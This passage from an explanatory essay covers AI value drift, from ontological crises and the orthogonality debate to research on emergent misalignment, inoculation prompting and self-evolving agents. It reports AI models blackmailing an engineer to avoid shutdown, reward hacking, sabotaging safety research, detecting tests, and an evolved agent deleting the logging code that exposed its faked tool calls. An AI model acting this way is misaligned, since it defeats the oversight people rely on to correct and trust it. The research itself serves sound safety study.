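The program picks the translator that makes the models' predictions agree best, without using the utility function. It found several local optima, which are translators that no small adjustment can improve. If two of them had the same total mismatch but gave the agent different goals, the method could not choose between them. De Blanc called the method ad hoc, noted that it would take too much computation for large models, and hoped to open the question rather than settle it.

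One reader raised a related problem. An agent wants to get as far as possible along a line of ten positions, worth 0 to 9, and then learns that each position is really ten smaller ones. If the translator matches the new positions 40 to 49 with the old position 4, they are all worth 4, and the agent has no reason to move from 40 to 49. A smoother rule would make them worth 4.0, 4.1 and so on. The reader suggested giving the agent preferences about how to extend its preferences, such as favouring smooth or simple rules. A note on the objection points out that a translator that blends neighbouring positions could also remove the jumps. With either remedy, somebody has to choose how to fill the gaps, because the original ten values don't determine the values in between.

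### When a translation is guaranteed

Some concepts can be carried into a new model without such a choice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of Bob's could work out the value of hers. Her variable has to meet two conditions:

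- Mediation: once she knows its value, one observation tells her nothing more about another.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough on its own to reveal its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. Alice can learn the temperature from either of two separate samples, and once she knows it, the exact motions of the molecules in one sample give her no further information about the other. De Blanc had illustrated a crisis with an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature and then discovers quantum mechanics. Judged by these two conditions, temperature is one of the easier concepts to rescue.

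Bob's variable must also satisfy mediation, so any information the two observations share has to pass through it. Alice's variable can be read off either observation alone, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that nothing weaker than redundancy would give Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use either observation as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be recoverable from each.

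The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but an agent still has to find it. Many concepts don't meet the theorem's conditions. It also requires the two models to make the same predictions about the relevant observations, and an agent often changes its ontology because its old predictions failed. Still, Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. This gives some reason to expect many everyday concepts to survive a change of model.

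### Whether goals and beliefs come apart

Using a values file assumes that the part of an agent that learns can be separated from the part that holds its goals. The orthogonality thesis may seem to support this. In Bostrom's version, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. *General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower version in three steps, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, that people able to build human-level AI could give it any goal, and that the same is true of any superintelligence people could build, directly or indirectly.

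Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal, there can be an arbitrarily intelligent agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent does not need to be more complicated than its intelligence and goal require.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all agents end up with the same goals if they become intelligent enough. Taylor's alternative, the obliqueness thesis, is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals converge, because agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with learning and values that stay the same.

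One of Taylor's arguments is the ontological crisis: smarter agents adopt better ontologies, and goals depend on ontologies. Another is that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose one paperclip machine thinks there is a one-in-three chance of an attempted robbery this year, and values every clip equally. A second machine puts the chance at one in two, but values a clip half as much if there is an attempted robbery. If a plan yields *a* clips with an attempted robbery and *b* clips without, the machines value it at

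First machine: a/3 + 2b/3

Second machine: ½ × a/2 + ½ × b = ¾ × (a/3 + 2b/3)

The second result is always three quarters of the first, so the machines rank every plan the same way, and an onlooker couldn't tell them apart by their choices.

Taylor's third argument uses logical inductors. If designers added a symbol for "value" to the statements that an inductor assigns probabilities to, the inductor would revise its probabilities for statements about value as it computed. It is hard to tell which revisions would be discoveries about a fixed goal and which would change the goal.

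Taylor offers these as intuitive arguments, and they vary in strength. The two machines show that observers can't always infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but the agent may still have a separate goal inside, since an engineer who wrote both programs would know which numbers were probabilities and which were values. The argument from ontologies is harder to answer because it applies even if the engineer has labelled everything correctly.

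Defenders reply that the orthogonality thesis requires only one suitable agent for each goal among all possible agents, as Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains. A version of AIXI that can care only about its inputs is therefore not a counterexample. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* opens by quoting the obliqueness thesis's author, who accepts that some design may be orthogonal but thinks almost none are. For example, programs that learn to play the video game Minecraft do badly when rewarded only for winning and better when rewarded for exploring and collecting resources, so their design suits some goals more than others. This is a good reason to doubt that designers can install any goal they like, but it doesn't show that a goal will change once it is installed.

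Another reply is that people survive changes of ontology all the time. One commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that people who stop believing in an all-powerful God can change their goals a great deal. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that, by default, an agent that finds that something it values is made of something else should value what it is made of in the same way. Someone who wants the world to be warm, and learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles, should go on wanting warmth. The article acknowledges that an agent that gave up on warmth would be just as consistent, so consistency alone won't lead an agent to the recommended answer.

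Gillis argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) that if an agent can get through ontological crises only by letting its values change, then any AI able to do pioneering science must be open to value drift. That would rule out a paperclip maximizer clever enough to take over the world. But the argument depends on that condition, and concepts like temperature suggest that an agent can get through some crises with its goal intact. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This describes evolved minds well, but a designed machine could also let its goal guide what it studies and still keep that goal fixed.

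### Uploaded minds

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontological crises are several problems that differ greatly in difficulty. Sometimes a new model only adds detail. Sometimes the object of a goal turns out not to exist, as when someone tells an agent to find a sister they don't have. And sometimes one concept turns out to cover things made in different ways.

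Suppose engineers tell an agent to protect people, at a time when every person has a living body. Years later it encounters uploaded minds, which are programs that copy a human brain in enough detail to talk, remember and plan as the original person did. A criminal threatens to delete a server full of them. Should the agent defend the server as it would a crowded building, or as it would any other computer?

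If the values file defines a person as a living human body, the agent won't protect the uploads unless it needs them for something else. It will protect them if the file defines a person as anything that can hold a conversation and make plans. Before uploads existed, both definitions might have covered nearly the same individuals, so the engineers could have chosen one without much thought, and error correction would preserve their choice.

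De Blanc's method would match an upload with whatever it most resembles in the old model. If the agent meets people only through text messages, uploads behave just like people and get the same value, 1. If it also has a heat camera, they look more like computers, which have no value. Suppose the method matches an upload 60% with "person" and 40% with "computer". Each upload is then worth 0.6, so the agent would save two uploads rather than one person, and anyone could make enough copies of an upload to outweigh a whole city.

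The agent also cannot rely on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. Before uploads existed, a heartbeat and a conversation were both good evidence that a person was present. An upload can hold a conversation but has no heartbeat, so the two signs are no longer evidence of the same fact. "Person" therefore fails the theorem's redundancy condition in exactly the case where the agent needs the theorem.

According to the weak orthogonality thesis, one superintelligence could protect uploads and another could ignore them. That is probably true, but we still couldn't say which had kept the old goal. The obliqueness thesis at least leads to a prediction. Taylor lists the view that a perfect upload would be conscious among several unintuitive claims that seem more popular with people who have thought about them for longer. A more intelligent agent might therefore be more likely to protect the server, but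 its agreement with other clever thinkers wouldn't mean that its engineers had intended it to protect uploads.

Arbital's default helps less here than it did with heat. If the agent discovers that people are made of neurons, then under the default it should go on protecting them. But an upload is a new thing that shares some of a person's parts and lacks others. *Ontology identification* compares such cases to chimpanzees, whose brains have much in common with ours but who lack our kind of language. Even if the facts about their brains were perfectly clear, people would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. The essay argues that redefining "person" in terms of brain parts "decides a value-laden question".

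A fact could settle the matter if the old goal came with a reason. If the engineers wrote "protect people, because they can suffer", the agent would need to find out whether uploads can suffer. That may be very hard, but it is a question about uploads rather than about the goal. The agent might also find notes the engineers left about uploads, or be able to ask them. But it needs a concept of "engineer" to know whom to ask, and that concept may also be unclear if some of the engineers have become uploads.

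Without such a reason or record, both extensions of the goal fit everything the agent did before uploads existed. Neither would clearly be value drift, because the earlier goal gives no grounds for choosing between them. Two copies of the agent with identical values files might disagree about defending the server because one studied medicine first and the other computing first.

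## Language models trained on new tasks

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and everything it has learned, including its values, is in its weights. Developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, then train it again to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, adjusts the same weights again, moving each one in whichever direction makes the desired answers more likely. Nobody knows of a group of weights that holds only a model's goals.

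A hypothetical model has two weights, *x* and *y*, which both start at zero. Its tendency to write insecure code is *x* + *y*, and its tendency to give harmful advice is *y*. Training it to write insecure code raises the first tendency to 1. The smallest change that does this adds 0.5 to each weight. The tendency to give harmful advice is then 0.5, even though none of the training examples contained advice. Adding 1 to *x* and leaving *y* alone would have avoided this, but the weights would have moved further, by 1 instead of about 0.7.

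Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody can tell just by inspecting them which tendencies depend on the same weights. Researchers can test this by training a model on one narrow task and checking whether its behavior changes on other tasks.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 programming examples. In each example, the assistant answered an ordinary request with code that had a security flaw, and didn't mention the flaw. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. A misaligned model is one whose conduct conflicts with what its developers intended, and Betley and colleagues called this spread of misalignment beyond the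 training task emergent misalignment.

Two control datasets used the same kinds of programming request. The assistant wrote secure code in one and the same insecure code as before in the other, but there the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the effect seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant.

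*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% for eight selected questions and 6% for 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

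Other training data can have a stronger effect than insecure code. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice raised its rate of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.08% to between 20% and 26%, compared with 4% after training on insecure code. Harmless data can also cause misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) reports some emergent misalignment in a model trained to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but none from training on popular tastes.

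Presenting the insecure code as educational doesn't always reduce misalignment. When Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The context seems to make a large difference in some models and little or none in others.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

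*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If so, harmless fine-tuning should do some of the same damage, and Kaczér and colleagues' results suggest that it does slightly. Fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate of misaligned answers to 1.34%, a third of the rate for insecure code. But fine-tuning on sound legal, medical and security advice never raised it above 0.33%, so erosion can't account for most of the effect.

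Kaczér and colleagues also describe work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become misaligned in only one domain. The imaginary model with two weights has the same property. On this account, training spreads the bad behavior across domains because that is the easiest way to learn it.

One possible reason so many kinds of bad behavior share weights is that a model learns from human writing which traits tend to go together. Someone who secretly adds flaws to other people's code probably isn't kind or honest in other respects. Training may make a model more likely to add such flaws by making that whole character more likely.

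In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for such characters inside four models. They used a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Changing individual features while the models were running made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

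Nadaf found something similar before any bad fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a model identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a set of directions for the speaker's character, and these overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects. Adding activity along these directions to the original model made as many as 45% of its answers misaligned, while adding random activity of the same size had no effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions will be afterwards.

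These results make shared character traits the best-supported explanation. The evidence is more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and saw the behavior change. But Nadaf's evidence comes from one model and doesn't show whether the shared structure came from the initial training on text or the later training as an assistant.

### Learning to cheat

Emergent misalignment can also arise without harmful examples. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For programming tasks, the score usually depends on whether the program passes tests. Passing them is a proxy for writing good code, and a model may learn to score well without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

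In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. As Jose and Stastny explain in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), these models also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny built their own version with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests that a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognizing the tests' inputs and returning the expected answers. Models that discovered these tricks soon used them nearly every time. Misalignment rose in these models as they began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to. In one of the misalignment tests, the model worked as an assistant at a trading firm and could get its role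 expanded by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

In Moser and colleagues' example of the gate with a time limit, updates that raised the timed score ruined the machine's inspections but affected nothing else. Here, learning to satisfy a proxy for good code also worsened how the models treated people in situations with no code to test.

### Changing what a behavior implies

If training on insecure code does less damage when the user has asked for that code, as Betley and colleagues' educational control suggests, developers can add such requests to the training data themselves. Two teams published this idea in October 2025 under the name inoculation prompting.

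Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to math questions written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model would pick up both habits. But during training the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation starts, and they removed it afterward. The model then answered in English but still often used capitals.

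Tan and colleagues did the same for emergent misalignment with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". In three settings, including insecure code, the models learned their narrow task but showed almost none of the broader misalignment. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the bad behavior less surprising. If the prompt already makes insecure code more likely, training would do less to change how the model behaves without the prompt.

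A further experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in capitals when its instructions called it Alice, and in Spanish when they called it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them. Irrelevant prompts didn't work, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the flaws in the code.

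Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on programming solutions that all cheated. During training, they told the model that its code should pass the test it could see and fail on other inputs. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before, apparently because it learned to write better code without learning to cheat. But the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In a test of whether models flatter their users, one prompt told the model to treat the user's solution as correct. Changing the prompt's first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

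Results elsewhere vary. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models cheated freely but were about as well aligned as models that never learned to cheat. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation removed only about a third to a half of the emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, though it worked better in a larger model. Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also repeated Anthropic's study, found no measurable benefit.

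Inoculation can also hide misalignment behind a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data containing 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When they asked the models for their names in the format used in those 90 answers, the models said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculating them with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in seven of the ten models. But when the researchers put the prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the answer "Hitler" in many cases.

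The educational control had a similar flaw. GPT-4.1 models trained on it seemed normal on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included a note that they were for a class.

Training a model on answers it wrote itself weakens these triggers. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 12% of the time after this kind of training, compared with 22% after training on another model's answers. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that triggers also weakened when researchers combined inoculation with training examples in which the model described itself. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests the more direct approach of training an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is repeated.

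Some researchers have tried to inoculate a model before training it on the bad data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) does this with an invented word that marks an environment as quarantined. Prompts containing the word later raised misalignment, often even when the prompt stated that the model was not in a quarantined environment.

Jose and Stastny instead trained their model on 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model's answers supported this view and defended it in debates. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents. Its runs scored from 0.37 to 0.55 on an overall measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. The documents were meant to break the link between cheating and bad character, but they may have strengthened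 it.

### Restricting what training can change

In the two-weight model, developers could prevent harmful advice by keeping *y* fixed during training. Training would then have to add 1 to *x*, and the model would learn only to write insecure code. With a real model, developers must first find out which changes to prevent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a normal model with a misaligned copy and picked out 20 internal features that could both cause the misalignment and reverse it. They then fine-tuned the normal model again while penalizing any movement of these features towards their misaligned levels. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the training minimizes

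task error + λ × (rise above the original level)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature starts at 2 and training pushes it to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If the feature falls to 1, there is no penalty.

Averaged over six kinds of training data, this penalty removed 93% of the emergent misalignment. It made the models only about 4% worse at their narrow task, which was to give bad advice or write flawed code. That is close to the separation that a values file is supposed to provide. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued the training, the misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. The model seems to have started using other features that had the same effect, because penalizing those as well kept the misalignment lower.

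Nadaf removed the directions for a speaker's character from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. However, the model no longer learned the narrow task at all. The task was to be a reckless adviser, which may be part of the character Nadaf removed. Blocking weight updates along the same directions had no effect on misalignment, so knowing which internal activity matters doesn't necessarily reveal which weights to protect.

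Kaczér and colleagues compared several other defenses. A KL penalty discourages changes in the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activity during training, so that training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it, and removes the direction afterwards. A third defense adds a small number of harmless examples to the training data, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probabilities than aligned models do. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful legal advice. A perfect defense would leave the middle column near zero and the last column at about 23%.

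| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0% |
| Harmful legal advice, no defense | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| With a KL penalty | 2.2% | 8.7% |
| With preventive steering | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 16.5% | 18.1% |
| With 5% selected harmless examples | 0.8% | 21.7% |

The KL penalty preserves the model's old behavior partly by preventing it from learning. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on an arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, it solved 30% of the problems at the first level of difficulty, but with the KL penalty it solved none. The penalty didn't cause this problem with questions in Faroese, perhaps because they departed less from what the model already knew. In reinforcement learning, ordinary training raised a small model's math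 accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with preventive steering its accuracy stayed at 66% or fell to 38%, depending on the steering strength.

Mixing in selected examples came closest to changing only the skill. These results come from single runs, though, and work by Dubiński and colleagues gives a reason to test such models further. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when instructed to write its answer as Python code. Training on harmless examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the Python format was 0.41%.

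### Teaching Claude why

Developers also deliberately fine-tune models to improve their values, but it is unclear whether good behavior learned in training generalizes as easily as bad behavior. Models might resist this retraining in the way Omohundro predicted, since researchers have already seen a model act to keep its values from being trained away.

Anthropic found that Claude 4, in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the average rate of misconduct on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

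The researchers got better results from examples that looked much less like the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Training on them brought the rate close to zero with about 1/28 of the data needed by the best set of dilemmas resembling the test. This result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why, and without this step the rate was 19%.

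Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on advice did best on a broad automated audit, whereas training directly on dilemmas like those in the test had improved the test score but not the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider such direct training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods.

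Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks about avoiding harm. But Kutasov and colleagues don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model less aligned on closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason through problems. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

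Training on good conduct can also carry over to new situations, but it seems to need more care than training on bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues found their successful methods by trying many versions of the training data on older models. A few thousand examples of bad advice can change a model's conduct almost everywhere, while thousands of examples of good conduct barely changed it in dilemmas of the same kind. This may be because refusing to blackmail someone reveals little about character, since a person might refuse out of kindness, caution or lack of interest. Thoughtful advice gives reasons, which may narrow down what kind of assistant would have written it.

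### Inferring goals from conduct

All these experiments measure how a model behaves in a sample of situations. Researchers then infer the model's goals from this behavior, and the inference can be wrong even when the measurements are accurate.

The sample of questions makes a large difference, as Betley and colleagues' rates of 20% and 6% show. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also tested a misaligned model on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions but handled harmful questions much as before.

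Rao and colleagues found that unimportant features of the training data can mislead researchers too. They made a model misaligned by training it on bad financial advice, then seemed to realign it with 40 examples of good advice. It stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round could make the model misaligned again.

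A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on how models work internally, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations because it had detected the test. Such a score may show only that the model can identify good behavior.

Asking the model about its values doesn't solve the problem. Jose and Stastny's model seemed to sincerely regard reward hacking as harmless, but this view didn't predict how the model would change when it learned to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

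Even perfect knowledge of a model's behavior might not reveal its goals. An assistant that writes insecure code may want to harm its users, or it may believe that they want insecure code. Taylor made the same point about agents that make the same choices despite having different beliefs and values. Inoculation prompting uses this ambiguity by giving the model a reason for the bad behavior that doesn't require a bad character.

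It is hard to say what goal the insecure-code models acquired, if having a goal means systematically choosing actions that achieve it. The models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave bad medical advice in only a minority of their answers, and these behaviors don't obviously serve a single end. The models may have started to talk like villains without pursuing any plan. The experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's dispositions, but weaker evidence of value drift.

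Looking inside a model helps because researchers can change a feature and see whether the model's behavior changes too. But they identified these features by their effects on answers, or by telling the model that a speaker was reckless. A feature for recklessness could belong to an agent that wants to do harm or to one that is indifferent to it.

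## AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and code

A developer can turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that gives it instructions, a memory and tools, and runs it repeatedly until it finishes a task. A self-evolving agent also uses its experience to update some of these parts or the model's weights. Most such agents repeatedly propose a change, test it, and keep or discard it.

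The robbed paperclip machine changed its locks because it predicted that new locks would mean more clips. A self-evolving agent adapts with the same kind of purpose if it uses its goal both to propose changes and to decide which ones to keep. In practice, that decision is often based on a score. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, points out that a high score on one task is evidence that a change is useful but doesn't justify reusing it everywhere.

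### Trial and selection in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's ambition but dropped its proofs, because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system would help. Their system begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. It then goes through 80 rounds of the same steps:

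1. A control program picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The control program tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on as many as 200 if it does well. If the agent still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

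On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added a tool for editing single lines instead of whole files, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The improvements carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

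The proposals are purposeful because a model reads what went wrong and predicts what would help. Random copying errors would hardly ever produce a working line editor. The control program, not the agents, decides which proposals spread by giving high-scoring agents more chances to have offspring. It also keeps weaker agents as possible parents, and the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their parents. A Gödel machine could not have made either of those score-lowering changes without a proof that it would be beneficial.

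The agents can't edit the control program or the model's weights, so after 80 rounds the model still has whatever goals it started with, and the standard of success is the same. The agents' methods change while the goals stay fixed, but this is because the designers prevented the agents from changing the goals. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later versions could also retrain the model and revise the selection process.

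Another run showed that selection can favor agents that defeat the test, even with these protections. Claude sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result without using the tool, and the researchers asked the system to fix this. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code added to its log whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant it had faked a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by finding and removing some of the fake tool use. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the detector could no longer catch fake tool use.

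The model may not have meant to cheat. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which is an ordinary reason to edit code. Selection favors changes that raise the score, as this one did, whatever the intent behind them. An agent can therefore drift away from its designers' aim even if every proposal is well meant. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that this kind of cheating happened more often when the code was visible.

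*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so it selects for the ability to improve. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

### Four routes to worse behavior

Programming scores don't measure most of what people want from an agent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines whether self-evolution causes harm through changes to an agent's model, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which the agent makes and combines its calls to the model).

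Researchers tested self-training with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets itself programming problems and trains on solving them. Every model they tested gave fewer safe answers afterward, and the decline was gradual in two models that they followed for 200 training steps. The models made their own training data, which contained nothing openly harmful, whereas emergent misalignment came from data that researchers had chosen for its flaws. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute Zero.

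Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by practicing on tasks of increasing difficulty. Before practice, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After practice, it carried out the instructions and clicked the links. Shao and colleagues call this forgetting, but the clicks alone don't show whether the agent has lost the skill of recognizing phishing sites or still recognizes them and clicks anyway, in which case it may have changed what it cares about. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that a model can forget a capability without becoming less safe, so researchers need to test for lost capabilities and reduced safety separately.

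An agent can change through its memory while its weights stay the same. An agent built on a large Qwen model spent three rounds fixing software and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes. They ran the same test on an agent whose workflow had evolved. As a simple remedy, they also told the first agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and the second to consider safety when choosing between solutions.

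| What evolved | Response to requests for harmful code | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Gave harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Gave harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result has a surprisingly simple explanation. The search for a better workflow began with a single call to the model and ended with a design that asks for three solutions and picks one. Suppose each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, and the last step always prefers a solution to a refusal. The agent then refuses only if all three attempts do:

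0.363³ ≈ 0.048

That is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so the match may be partly luck. But Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to choose the more detailed solution, even when it was more harmful. The agent became more likely to produce harmful code because it combined the model's answers in a new way, although the model itself was no more likely to write such code than before.

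An agent can also learn the wrong lesson about its job from its memory. In 40 test cases, researchers gave leading models a record of past actions and the ratings they had earned. A medical agent whose record showed high ratings for reassurance told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or employers 71.8% of the time with the records and never without them. However, the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the result doesn't show how often agents acquire misleading memories.

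In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent's memory built up by itself. The agent behaved well until somewhere between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. After that, it treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. It had learned a better method if its goal was to get high ratings, or a false belief if its goal was to serve the business well. Either way, clearing the memory would remove the lesson, so it is hard to call this a change in final goals.

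The tool results resemble goal drift even less. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack a file in the first task, then reuse it in the second on a file designed to overwrite something important. The agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. This is a high rate of careless programming, but with no earlier rate for comparison, it doesn't show that the agents became more careless.

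The agents also adopted tools from public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best agent rejected only 7.28% of the projects. When the researchers told it to check projects for safety, it rejected 69%. The agent could therefore recognize the danger in most of these projects, but it rarely did so without being told to check.

### Attacks and ordinary drift

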